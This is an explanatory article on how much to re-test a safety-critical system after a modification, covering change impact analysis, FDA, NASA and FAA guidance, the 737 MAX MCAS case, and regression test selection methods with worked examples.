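# How much to re-test after changing a safety-critical system, and when later checks can count instead

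## Why a change reopens the question of safety

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as aircraft flight controls, the emergency cooling of a nuclear reactor, the shutdown system of a chemical plant or the software in an infusion pump. Before such a system enters use, its makers and owners test it, inspect it and analyse its design to gather evidence that it is safe. A modification is any later change to the system's design, code, settings, parts, training or operating instructions. For example, a technician might replace a worn part with a newer model, a programmer might correct an error, an operator might move an alarm limit, or a company might retrain the model behind its chatbot. Engineers compare the modified system with the baseline, which is the version that last passed its checks. After every modification, someone has to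 judge how much of the old evidence still holds and how much new evidence to collect before the return to service, which is the decision to rely on the system again.

### A new valve controller

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel in which the pressure can rise dangerously. A sensor measures the pressure, and when the reading passes a limit, a logic unit sends a trip signal to a valve controller, which shuts a valve to cut off the feed. The controller breaks, and because its maker no longer sells that model, a technician fits the successor. The plant has many test results for its shutdown system, but they come from tests with the old controller, so some may no longer apply.

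Some of the earlier evidence still holds after the controller is replaced. A test result describes the thing tested, in the configuration and under the conditions of that day. Applying it to a changed system requires an argument that the change could not have altered the result, which engineers record in a change impact analysis. That argument is easy to make for last month's sensor calibration, because the controller has no influence on the sensor. Nobody can make it for the valve's closing time. The valve shut in six seconds two years ago, against a limit of ten, but it was running with the old controller, so somebody has to measure the closing time again.

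Measuring the closing time is only half of the check, though. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) asks a manufacturer who changes a device's software to show that the change works as intended and that it has not harmed other parts of the product. The same two checks apply to the valve. If the technician sends a trip signal and the valve shuts in five seconds, the new controller works as intended. But perhaps the old controller let a spring close the valve whenever the signal wire broke, while the new one, with its factory settings, holds the valve where it is. Or the new controller may draw more current when it starts, which lowers the voltage on a supply that it shares with an alarm. A test of the closing time would not reveal either of these unintended effects.

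Each of these is a regression, meaning something that worked in the baseline and no longer works after the modification. A regression test looks for one. Here the technician would disconnect the signal wire and see whether the valve still closes. In software, FDA describes regression testing as rerunning the test cases that the program used to pass and comparing the new results with the old.

These two faults are dangerous because ordinary operation gives no sign of them. When a cooling pump fails, it stops pumping and an operator notices. But the shutdown valve stays open for months, and during that time a controller that cannot close it looks exactly like one that can. A fault that stays hidden until a test or a real need for the function reveals it is called a latent fault. Engineers call the real need a demand. Here, a demand occurs when the pressure rises too high and the valve has to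 shut. If no test reveals the fault first, a demand will, and by then it is too late to repair anything.

Verification and validation are different, though people in software often use the terms interchangeably. Verification produces evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation produces evidence that those requirements suit the users' needs and intended use. For example, timing the valve against the ten-second limit is verification, and checking whether ten seconds is fast enough for the reaction in this vessel is validation. The distinction matters after a modification because, if a plant switches to a faster reaction, its valve can pass every test on file and still close too late.

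### Why a small change is not a small risk

An engineer can often argue that a hardware change stays local because the parts are physically separate, with the controller in one cabinet and the sensor in another. Software offers less separation to rely on. FDA warns that a seemingly small local change to software may significantly affect the whole system, so it asks manufacturers to re-establish the software's validation after any change, even a small one. It gives three reasons. Programs branch, executing different commands for different inputs, so a defect on a rarely used branch can stay hidden until long after the product has reached the market. Software is quick and easy to alter, which tempts managers into thinking that its problems are easy to correct. And the person who alters it may never have met the people who wrote the original.

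Unlike a valve, software does not wear out, and it can improve with age as its makers find and remove latent defects. But each fix is itself a modification and can introduce a new defect. NASA's *SWE-191*, the entry on regression testing in its software engineering handbook, notes that corrected code often contains new errors. NASA requires regression testing for modifications after the first release, including bug fixes, enhancements, configuration changes and connections to other systems. The entry adds that even a minor change can disrupt a system running close to its capacity.

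Standards and regulators generally require more rigour when modifying a system whose failure would do more harm. FDA ties the extent of validation to the software's complexity and safety risk, and expressly not to the firm's size or resources. A low-risk device may need only a basic set of activities, and the manufacturer adds to them as the risk rises. NASA generally accepts less regression testing for very minor code changes, but it requires teams to repeat the safety tests for safety-critical code, and for software that runs on the same platform, whatever the size of the change. A one-line edit near the shutdown logic can therefore need more testing than a complete redesign of a screen that displays past production figures.

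### What the recall records can and cannot tell

The best-known figures on the danger of modifications come from FDA's 2002 guidance, which reported an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. FDA attributed 242 of the recalls (7.7%) to software failures, and traced 192 of those (79%) to defects introduced by changes made after the software's initial production and distribution. These figures describe devices from the 1990s, but most of the guidance still stands. A newer FDA guidance supplements it and replaces only the section on software used in production and quality systems.

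Later counts are very different. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) lists 746 recalls with a software cause in fiscal years 2008 to 2012, about 15% of all device recalls in those years. Only 49 of the 746 are labelled "software change control". The newest count, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* by Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), covers 43,100 recalls of devices that had reached the US market through the 510(k) route, the FDA's usual procedure for moderate-risk devices. Of these, 3,715 had a software cause. Less than 8% of those are labelled as changes, 157 as "software design change" and 126 as "software change control".

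The 79% and 8% figures are not directly comparable, because the early analysis looked at when a defect had entered the software, while the later labels name the kind of failure. In the 2014 report, each recall has only one label. A defect that a programmer introduced during an update five years after launch could easily be labelled "software design", which is by far the largest software label in both later counts. The labels are also coarse. In the data of Chen and colleagues, about a quarter of all recalls fall under "other" or "under investigation by firm", and the underlying analysis comes mainly from the manufacturers. Manufacturers may well have become better at controlling changes since the 1990s, but we cannot tell from these figures.

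A more basic problem with all three counts is that they start from recalls and leave out every modification that did no harm, so they can't show how often changes lead to recalls. Changing device software would be very risky if the 192 recalls came from a thousand changes, but very safe if they came from a million. Even the 79% may be weak evidence of how risky a single change is. FDA points out that maintenance can make up a very large part of software's lifetime cost. If most of the work on a program happens after its first release, most of its defects will probably be introduced then too, even if no single later change is more error-prone than the original programming.

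Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, count modifications as well as recalls, though for a different population. They followed 373 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and implants, that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the FDA had also approved 10,776 modifications to these devices, about two thirds of which concerned manufacturing processes and not the device itself. Over the same period 97 of the devices were recalled, 193 times in all. Even if each recall had come from a different modification, fewer than 2% of the modifications would have led to a recall.

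In a statistical model that allowed for the type of device, one more modification a year was still associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a recall in the most serious class. The model used the square root of the cumulative number of modifications, so the 28% is better read as a rough estimate than as a fixed increase for each extra modification. Dubin and colleagues say their study cannot prove causation, because a device in heavy use might collect both more modifications and more recalls. The riskiest kind of modification, which is also the only kind for which the FDA demands clinical data, showed no separate link with recalls in that model. The researchers think the clinical data may offer some protection, but there were only 132 such modifications, so chance could also explain the result.

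The records also make any single case hard to follow. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to the region of a heart pump around a part called the bend relief. In 2012 the maker recalled the pump, in the most serious class, because the bend relief was coming loose. The FDA's database lists both events but, as Dubin and colleagues point out, not whether one led to the other.

Most modifications probably do no serious harm, but a few do a great deal, so a low average rate of harm is little reassurance to someone deciding about one particular change. Two models of the wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart reached the market as modifications of devices from the mid-1990s. Surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients before the recalls of 2007 and 2011, and Dubin and colleagues report that they were linked to multiple deaths.

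### Repeating everything, or only some of it

Repeating every test after every modification is cautious, but it only checks the same sample of inputs again, because nobody can test a sizeable program with every possible input. FDA also warns that software may still contain errors when testing finds none, because the testing may have been superficial. Some old tests will check for behaviour that the modification deliberately replaced, so someone has to rewrite or discard them.

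Retesting everything is also expensive, and NASA concedes that for complex systems the cost and time can be prohibitive. Testing physical equipment creates problems that testing software does not. To test the shutdown valve fully, the plant has to stop its feed, and every closure against full pressure wears the seat and seals a little. Technicians have to disconnect and reconnect equipment, and one who forgets to reconnect the trip signal creates a fault that the test was meant to find. During the test, the plant either stands idle or runs without its protection. If the modification is a repair, the known fault remains while testing delays the repair. Requiring a full retest for every small correction also gives owners a reason to put corrections off.

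Repeating too few tests can leave a latent fault in the shutdown system until a periodic test or a demand exposes it. Until then, the operators run the vessel on the assumption that the shutdown valve will close. They may be worse off than if they knew the valve was broken, because then they would at least watch the pressure themselves. Decision-makers see a week of lost production in that month's accounts but may never find out that a necessary test was skipped, which probably pushes them towards testing too little.

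NASA's rule is a compromise between the two. Engineers select among the ordinary tests but repeat all the safety tests. This works if they can say which tests are the safety tests and the list is short enough to run each time. Otherwise, they need another way to decide when to stop. FDA acknowledges that testing has to end at some point and that developers find it "hard to know how much evidence is enough". Checks are enough, or "adequate", when they support the claim that the changed system is safe to use, by a criterion stated beforehand. The claim has to be specific, such as "the valve closes within ten seconds on a trip signal, and also when the signal wire breaks", because a claim like "the controller works" gives no criterion.

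The evidence does not have to come entirely from new tests or all at once. Suppose the plant will stop for its yearly maintenance in three months, when the valve will have to close under full pressure anyway. The engineers might ask to count that closure as one of the checks the new controller needs. If whoever is responsible formally accepts it, the closure receives credit, meaning that a check made for another purpose or at another time fulfils a verification requirement. A follow-up check is a test, inspection or period of monitoring that takes place after the return to service. Giving credit can be entirely reasonable, but it can also be a way of skipping a test. If an operator closes the valve by hand from the control room during the shutdown, the trip signal plays no part, so the closure provides no evidence about the path from the logic unit to the controller. Even with a perfect follow-up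 check, the plant depends for three months on something that nobody has yet shown to work.

The technician who has just fitted the new controller, like anyone else who changes a safety-critical system, needs to know what they must check before the system returns to service and what they may check later.

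## Working out what a change can affect

To decide what to check again, engineers first work out what the change could have affected. In a change impact analysis, they trace the effects from the changed part to every requirement, component and procedure that depends on it, and name a check for each effect. If they overlook an effect, nobody plans a check for it.

### From the baseline to a list of checks

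In AC 00-69, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft, describes what such an analysis should contain. The engineers begin by recording which released version is the baseline. This matters because if the installed program contains a patch that nobody filed, a comparison with the filed version will miss whatever the patch does.

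Next, the engineers summarise the changes and list the new functions and the problem reports they intend to close. A problem report describes the conditions under which something went wrong, so the engineers can recreate them and check whether the fault is gone. An edit that matches no problem report, request or new function needs an explanation before anyone can judge its effects.

The engineers then go through eight items and ask whether the modification changes any of them:

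- **Software level**, the grade of rigour that the software needs given the harm its failure could do. Pilots might start to rely on a display that they used to treat as background information.
- **Development or verification environment**, such as the simulator that the engineers use for testing.
- **Software processes**, such as the way colleagues review each other's code.
- **Tools.** A new version of a compiler can turn the same source code into different machine instructions.
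- **Processor, other hardware and their interfaces.**
- **Configuration data**, especially settings that switch functions on or off.
- **Software interfaces and input/output requirements**, such as the units or the range of a value that one program sends to another.
- **Requirements, design, architecture and code**, including parts that nobody edited but that the change affects.

For each item that applies, they describe the impact and name the activities that will address it. A new compiler, for example, might require rerunning tests on the recompiled program even though the source code is the same.

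AC 00-69 only offers advice. The procedure it supports is in the FAA's AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). AC 20-115D covers modifications to software approved under older editions of DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software. Before modifying the software, a company reviews the software's service record and plans how to resolve any safety-related faults. It then uses the change impact analysis to decide how far the modification extends, what it affects, and what verification will ensure that the software performs its intended function and still meets the agreed standard. The company carries out that verification and summarises the analysis in its certification plan or its final summary. It may use another method, but if it chooses this one, it must follow it in full. The European regulator, EASA, has almost the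 same wording in its own *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems such as the pressure vessel's shutdown system, also requires an impact analysis before a modification. If the change affects safety, the engineers go back to the life-cycle phase it affects, which may be the original hazard analysis, and work through the later phases again.

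None of these procedures relies on the size of an edit alone to determine what it can affect. An older manual for FAA staff, the *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), ruled out counting lines of code as a way to decide whether a change was minor. It gave rough warning signs instead, such as a change that leaves less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time to spare. Even unedited software could need new verification. The manual's example is a computer that measures airspeed and altitude, approved for small piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet and then installed in a business jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The FAA cancelled the manual in March 2018, and its replacement, also called *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), omits the chapters on changes. AC 00-69 covers some of the same material but gives no numerical thresholds.

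### How effects travel through software

Two parts of a program have data coupling when one sets a value that the other uses. They have control coupling when one triggers the other or determines when it runs. The FAA wants both analysed because the two analyses serve different purposes.

Data coupling matters because an unedited part can fail when it receives values that nobody tested it with. If a programmer changes a pressure routine to return kilopascals instead of bar, every routine that reads the result will use a pressure a hundred times too high, even though its own code hasn't changed. Control coupling matters because an edit can make another part run too late, in the wrong order or not at all, even when the values are all correct. Suppose one routine stores the highest pressure of the past minute, a second sounds an alarm if that value is too high, and a third clears the value. If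 an edit makes the third run before the second, the alarm never sounds.

The edition of DO-178 in force in 2007 required companies to confirm that their tests had covered both data coupling and control coupling between components, but it gave no measurable criterion for this. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), which Boeing wrote for the FAA, addressed this gap. It split control coupling into requirements on the order in which components run, on their timing, and on the decisions by which one component determines whether another runs. It proposed listing every dependency between components and identifying the test, review or analysis that covers it, or justifying in writing why none does. Chilenski and Kurtz expected ordinary tests of the requirements to exercise most dependencies anyway, so engineers would mainly have to record which test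 covered which dependency.

The current edition, DO-178C, still has this objective. According to *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this purpose, the objective applies to the three most critical software levels, and the top two also require independent checking.

Tracing the couplings divides a program into three groups. Engineers verify the edited parts in full. For unedited parts that the change affects, the FAA's cancelled manual recommended testing the affected functions and the connections to other parts. It did not require engineers to measure again how thoroughly the tests exercise the code inside those parts. The remaining parts could keep their earlier approval, but only after engineers had also checked memory and timing. Two routines that exchange no data can still compete for the same processor, and if one becomes slower,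 the other can miss its deadline.

### Changing one number in a pressure routine

Suppose the logic unit on the pressure vessel reads its sensor ten times a second. The readings jitter, so a short routine smooths them with a filter:

new smoothed value = old smoothed value + *k* × (latest reading − old smoothed value)

The constant *k* sets how strongly each new reading counts. A programmer lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05 because the jitter kept setting off false alarms. If the jitter is random from one reading to the next, this roughly halves how much of it gets through. The edit changes one number and closes one problem report.

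The smoothed value now follows the real pressure more slowly. When the pressure rises steadily, the value lags by (1 − *k*)/*k* readings. That lag was 4 readings (0.4 seconds) and is now 19 readings (1.9 seconds). To find out what this could affect, an engineer looks up every routine that uses the smoothed value.

| Function that uses the smoothed value | With *k* = 0.2 | With *k* = 0.05 | What to check |
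| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip signal during a steady rise | 0.4 s late | 1.9 s late | Total time until the valve is shut |
| Alarm for surges lasting one second | Registers 89% of the surge | Registers 40% | Simulated surges, alarm limit |
| Trip logic, which starts two seconds after a restart | Value has covered 99% of the way from zero to the real pressure | 64% | Restart with the vessel under pressure |
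| Warning that the sensor has frozen, given when the value barely moves | Normal jitter | About half the jitter | False warnings from a healthy sensor |

The late trip signal breaks a requirement. Suppose the hazard analysis allows 12 seconds from the moment the real pressure passes the limit until the valve is shut. The valve may take 10 seconds and the logic takes half a second, so the total was 10.9 seconds with the old filter and is 12.4 with the new one. The calculation has to use 10 seconds for the valve, even though it closed in five when the technician last timed it, because the plant accepts any valve that closes within 10. Next year's valve could take 9.8 seconds and pass its own test, but the total would be 12.2 seconds. The programmer could set *k* to 0.07, which gives a total of 11.8 seconds, or ask for a stricter limit on the valve.

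The restart problem comes from control coupling. Another part of the program waits two seconds for the smoothed value to settle, then starts the trip logic. With the new constant, two seconds is too short, so the vessel could briefly be well over its limit after each restart without causing a trip. A test that begins with the system already running would never show this.

Many other things stay the same. The routine does the same arithmetic with a different number, so it needs no more memory or processor time. A steady pressure still gives the correct reading once the filter has settled. The check for a broken sensor wire uses the raw signal, so the filter cannot delay it. The valve still closes as fast as before once it receives the trip signal. The temperature routine is unaffected if it has its own constant. If it shares this one, the engineer has to trace the temperature alarms as well.

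The FAA's cancelled manual listed filters among the settings whose effects an analysis should examine. It also suggested that a new gain (a multiplying factor in a control program) might count as a minor change if it lay within a range that the company had originally tested and approved. By the same reasoning, if the plant had tested its whole shutdown system with values of *k* from 0.04 to 0.3, most of the work in the table would already be done. Testing a range takes more work at the start but greatly reduces the work needed for later adjustments.

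### The change to MCAS

After changing MCAS on the 737 MAX, Boeing redid an important safety analysis but did not submit the result to the regulator. MCAS is flight-control software that can push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing developed it to address stability issues that the new, larger engines and their position caused in certain flight conditions (House Transportation Committee, 2020). During development Boeing gave MCAS more authority over the stabiliser. According to news reports, it could move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees in the original design and 2.5 degrees in the final one.

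The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In its preliminary summary of the aircraft's review, the FAA listed safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor for the angle of the oncoming air and its ability to repeat nose-down commands.

According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the Secretary of Transportation ordered an audit by her department's inspector general nine days after the second crash, and the inspector general published a first account in June 2020. That account, as reported in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, revealed that Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016, after making MCAS more powerful. Boeing concluded that the hazard would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react,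 because the pilot could not then regain control, but it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. It did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA for review or acceptance.

So Boeing had reconsidered the hazard, but much of the work that depended on it did not follow:

- **The FAA's engineering review.** Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, the speed trim system, that would activate only in limited conditions. As a result, AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) explains, FAA engineers never reviewed it in detail with Boeing and concentrated on the larger engines, the spoilers and the landing gear.
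- **The decision on pilot training.** The FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the revision, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of training told the inspector general that they did not, as Courthouse News reported.
- **The description of the system.** An international panel of regulators examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the panel found that the description Boeing gave the FAA lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down. Boeing had not updated those details as the design changed.

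Labeling MCAS a "modification" was a large part of the problem. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff had discussed treating it as an add-on to an existing function, because presenting it as new might bring more certification and training work. Anyone who accepts that description will compare MCAS with the old speed trim system and see a small change. Comparing the 2016 version with the earlier, weaker MCAS would have been more useful, because it would have shown that much more now depended on how quickly pilots reacted. That affects crew procedures and training, which an impact analysis should cover. We can't tell whether FAA engineers would have rejected the four-second assumption if they had seen the revised assessment, but they could have asked for evidence.

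Following the official process did not prevent any of this. In a later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that the FAA had followed its established procedures. But World of Aviation reported that the office also judged that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models.

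### Dependencies that nobody recorded

A change impact analysis finds only the dependencies that someone has recorded or that an engineer can derive. Records include interface documents and tables that link each requirement to its code and tests. Software tools can derive other dependencies from the code. NASA describes one such method, program slicing, which finds all the statements that can affect a given variable. Dependencies are harder to trace in a neural network, which has no separate parts that each implement a known requirement.

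Even a perfect analysis of the code would miss dependencies outside it. The new valve controller weakens a neighbouring alarm by drawing more current from a shared electrical supply, which appears in no program. Boeing's four seconds were an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Operators may also come to rely on something nobody designed, such as a flicker in the pressure reading that shows the sensor is working, and a better filter would remove it.

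Engineers deal with this problem in two main ways. One is partitioning, which means building barriers between parts of a system so that a fault cannot spread from one to another, even through an unknown dependency. On a shared computer, the hardware can prevent one program from writing to another's memory, and a scheduler can give each program a fixed share of processor time. If the barriers hold, an engineer who changes one program mainly has to examine what it deliberately sends to the others. The FAA's cancelled manual applied its change procedure to each affected partition separately and required an analysis showing that the change had not weakened the barriers.

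Partitioning stops interference, but it doesn't stop one part from sending another a wrong value through a connection they are meant to have. The over-smoothed pressure would pass through any partition, because the trip logic needs a pressure reading. A partition would not have kept MCAS from moving the stabiliser either, because MCAS was designed to move it. Partitions can also have faults, which is a good reason for NASA's rule of repeating the safety tests even when the change is to other software on the same platform. Those tests may catch an effect that the analysis missed, if one of them happens to exercise it.

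The other answer is independent review, where people who did not make the change look for effects its makers missed. An outsider is more likely to ask why four seconds is a reasonable assumption. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* records that after the two crashes, the FAA appointed a team of outside specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS.

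But reviewers can only question what they know about. During the original certification, the FAA delegated more and more of the work to Boeing. The inspector general counted 28 of 87 detailed projects delegated in late 2013 and 79 of 91 three years later. The international panel, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, held that delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to make an independent assessment.

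Reviewers also need evidence that the company has not influenced. While recertifying the MAX, the FAA ran simulator tests to measure how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

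## Choosing which tests to run again

For software, many of the checks that a change impact analysis identifies as necessary already exist as tests that the baseline passed. The simplest policy is to run all of them again. When that takes too long, engineers can run only a subset (regression test selection), or keep every test but start with those most likely to fail (test prioritisation).

Prioritisation omits no tests, so engineers who run the whole list will find whatever a full retest would find. They learn of a failure sooner and can start repairing it. But they must run every test to know that a version passes, so the ordering saves no time on the version that returns to service. Selection saves time on every version, but an omitted test may be the one that would have failed.

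### Selecting every test that a change could affect

Under some conditions, engineers can leave out a test without losing anything. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, call a test **modification-revealing** if its output differs between the baseline and the new version. A test is **modification-traversing** if it runs new or changed code, or if it used to run code that has been removed. A selection method is **safe** if it never omits a modification-revealing test. "Safe" here describes only the choice of tests, not whether the system is safe to use.

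No general procedure can identify in advance exactly which tests are modification-revealing, meaning that their output will change. Modification-traversing tests, which run changed code, are easier to find. Under the right conditions they include all the revealing tests, because a test that runs none of the changed code goes through the same steps as before and gives the same output. Selecting every traversing test is therefore safe under those conditions, though it also selects some tests whose output stays the same.

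*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), also by Rothermel and Harrold, describes an algorithm that does this. While the tests run on the baseline, a tool records which steps each test takes from one statement to the next. After the modification, the algorithm walks through the old and new programs in parallel, following both sides of every branch. It continues as long as the next statements have the same text. Where the text differs, it selects every test that took that step in the baseline and stops following that path.

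Here is a ten-line version of the pressure vessel's trip logic. It should trip at 12 bar or more, and when a broken sensor wire makes the reading negative.

```
 1  read pressure p
 2  if p < 0 then
 3      turn on the sensor fault light
 4      send the trip signal
 5      stop
 6  if p >= 12 then
 7      send the trip signal
 8      add 1 to the trip counter
 9  store p in the log
10  stop
```

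A programmer moves the limit into a settings file, so the plant can change it without new code, and rewrites line 6 as `if p > limit then`. The file contains the right number, 12, but the programmer typed `>` where the old line had `>=`.

The algorithm finds that lines 1 and 2 match. On the branch where *p* is negative, lines 3 to 5 also match and the path ends. On the other branch, line 6 differs, so the algorithm selects every test whose execution went from line 2 to line 6.

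| Test | Reading | Lines run in the baseline | Selected | Result on the new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 bar | 1–5 | No | Trips, as before |
| B | 5 bar | 1, 2, 6, 9, 10 | Yes | No trip, as before |
| C | 12 bar | 1, 2, 6–10 | Yes | **No trip, but used to trip** |
| D | 15 bar | 1, 2, 6–10 | Yes | Trips, as before |

Tests B, C and D all run the changed line, but only C reveals the fault. An engineer who picked just one of them at random to save more time would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. The odds can be far worse, as in a faulty version of a 512-line program that Rothermel and Harrold describe. Of the 5,542 tests, 4,658 ran changed code and only three revealed the fault. One test picked at random from the 4,658 has a 0.06% chance of finding it.

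Deleting code can also make it necessary to run a test again. If the programmer had accidentally removed line 4, the vessel would no longer trip on a broken wire. The walk would find a difference at line 4 and select test A. A method that selects only tests of lines in the new version could miss test A.

### What has to stay the same

The guarantee holds only if the baseline passed every test in the suite and testers can identify obsolete tests, whose input or expected result no longer fits the specification. Apart from the code, everything that could influence the output must also be the same in the old and new test runs. Rothermel and Harrold call this last condition controlled regression testing.

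Keeping everything except the changed code the same between test runs is often the hardest condition to meet. If a company moves its program to a computer with less memory or uses a new compiler, a test can fail even if it runs none of the changed lines. When two routines run at the same time, their order may vary between runs, so a test that passed once can later fail on the same code.

Shared data can also break the guarantee. Suppose the programmer corrects line 6, and a month later someone types 120 instead of 12 into the settings file. The code hasn't changed, so the algorithm selects no tests, even though the vessel has lost its protection against high pressure. Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues point out in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) that selection based on which code each test runs typically misses changes to configuration files.

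Rothermel and Harrold accept that controlled testing isn't always practical, but think engineers should work towards it. If nobody can reproduce a timing effect, it isn't clear that any test, even in a full retest, has ever exercised it. That is a good reason to make tests repeatable, but repeatability doesn't restore the guarantee after a change of computer or compiler. Engineers then have to rely on their impact analysis or rerun every test.

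### How much work selection saves

On seven small programs, Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm selected 56% of the tests on average. On part of an internet game with about 49,000 lines of code, it selected an average of only 4.8% of 1,035 tests across five real later versions. They concluded that selection can save more on large programs, but size isn't the only factor. The algorithm selected 94% of the tests for one small program, because most of that program's tests run most of its code. The filter constant in the pressure routine is a similar case. The changed line runs ten times a second, so nearly every test of the logic unit runs it, and a safe method leaves out almost no tests.

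Engineers can estimate how many tests a safe method will select before they commit to using one. In *Predicting the Cost-Effectiveness of Regression Testing Strategies* (1996), Rosenblum and Weyuker suggest counting how many tests run each function. The average count, divided by the number of tests in the suite, predicts what fraction a safe method will select after a change to one typical function. If a suite has 200 tests and an average of 160 run each function, a safe method will select about 80% of the suite. Selection is worthwhile only if the analysis takes less time than running the other 40 tests.

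Time spent on analysis and time spent testing are not always interchangeable, though. Rosenblum and Weyuker describe projects that share a specially equipped laboratory and get at most a few hours a week in it, typically at night. Hours of analysis on idle office computers can then be worthwhile even if they avoid only a few tests. The same applies to a plant that has to stop its feed every time it tests a valve.

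Jones (2016), in *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada*, found a much larger saving by combining two kinds of data about software written in Ada, a programming language used in safety-critical systems. Static data, which a tool reads from the source code, show which packages (groups of related routines) depend on which others. Dynamic data show which routines each test ran. Using static data alone tends to select too many tests, sometimes all of them, while using dynamic data alone can miss dependencies that didn't appear in earlier runs. When one routine changes, the tool selects the tests that ran it. When something shared by a whole package changes, the tool also follows the dependencies into other packages and selects the tests that ran any affected routine.

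Jones tried this on nine files from IRONSIDES, a domain name system (DNS) server, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. He had 573 tests and made 93 changes, one at a time. Running every test after every change took 53,289 test runs, while using the tool took 1,347, or 97% fewer. Total time fell by 84%, because rebuilding the test environment took much longer than running the tests.

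The 97% figure does not measure how many faults the tool would miss. Each change only inserted `null;`, a statement that does nothing, so no change could make a test fail. A tool that selected no tests would have scored 100% without missing a fault. All the changes were also inside single routines, which favours selection, and the automatically generated tests covered less than half of the code. Jones, who worked for the company that makes the tool, argues that its design errs towards running too many tests. That may be true, but checking it would require changes that introduce faults.

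### Testing after one change or after ten

Programmers often make several changes before anyone runs the tests. Kim, Porter and Rothermel studied how this affects selection in *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Application Frequency*. They inserted one to ten faults at once into eight programs, treating each fault as a change. After one change, Rothermel and Harrold's safe algorithm selected a median of 66.5% of the tests. Across all runs, the median was 97.4%, so the algorithm often left out almost none of them.

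A minimal selection has just enough tests to run every changed statement once. After one change, it used 0.4% of the tests and found 16% of the faults that the full suite could reveal. After ten changes, it used 2% of the tests and found 60% of those faults. The researchers could not explain why the improvement was so large.

Kim and colleagues also tried picking tests at random, which requires no analysis. A random quarter of the suite found a median of 96.8% of the faults that the full suite could reveal. But this is only a median, and most of these faults could be revealed by several tests. If only one test can reveal a fault, a random quarter misses it three times out of four. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that for some safety-critical systems the consequences of a missed fault may be too serious to allow any method that isn't safe.

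A repeat of the experiment used real changes to a DNA-mapping program with 205,000 lines of code. A safe method selected a median of 16% of the tests after one to three changes, and about half after four or more.

In the first experiment, even the full suite became less effective as changes accumulated. With ten faults, it could reveal a median of only 89% of them. One fault can hide another, for example, by sending the program down a different path. This is a good reason to run a safe selection after every small change, while the selection is still short and a failure points to a recent edit. Engineers can still run the whole suite once before the system returns to service.

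### Predicting which tests will fail

Some companies change their software so often that even a safe selection takes too long. Many use tools that work with whole files instead of single statements. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes one of these tools, Ekstazi, which tracks the files each test depends on. Larger units make selection less precise, so more tests run unnecessarily.

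Another approach is to train a model to predict which tests will fail. At T-Technologies, where Plyusnin and colleagues work, the largest software projects receive up to 100 changes a day. An older tool that used coverage records and staff-written rules still selected 40–50% of the tests on one key project. The researchers trained a model on two months of test results. It ranks the tests by their predicted chance of failure, based on which files changed, how often those files had changed recently, and how often each test had failed in the past four weeks.

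They evaluated the model on the next two weeks of results. The top 15% of the ranking contained 97% of the failing tests, and they report over 95% in live use. The top 0.8%, about 50 tests, contained only 60%. They also describe a deployment that runs at most 50 tests per change. The company also runs batches of tests at night, which can catch some of the failures the selection missed, but a plant that restarts the same afternoon would already be running by then.

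Researchers often score an ordering by its average percentage of faults detected. If *m* of *k* tests fail, the score is

1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests) / (*m* × *k*) + 1 / (2*k*)

In the trip example, only test C fails. Running C first among the four tests gives a score of 0.875, and running it last gives 0.125. The model at T-Technologies scored 0.95 on the company's own data.

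This score gives a misplaced button and a missing trip signal the same weight. Predictions based on past failures also work poorly for safety tests. The tests' own failure history influenced the model more than any other group of inputs, so a shutdown test that has passed for ten years would probably rank low, even though its failure would matter most. NASA's rule of repeating all the safety tests avoids this problem, and engineers can still use predictions to order the rest.

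### A safe selection from a poor suite

Every selection method chooses among existing tests. In the DNA-mapping program, 82% of the changes were in code that no test reached. In 62% of the versions, programmers had modified three of the program's libraries, whose functions no test exercised. When no test reaches a change, a safe method selects no tests for it, and its guarantee still holds because there was no relevant test to omit. Kim and colleagues had to exclude these changes when they calculated each method's effectiveness.

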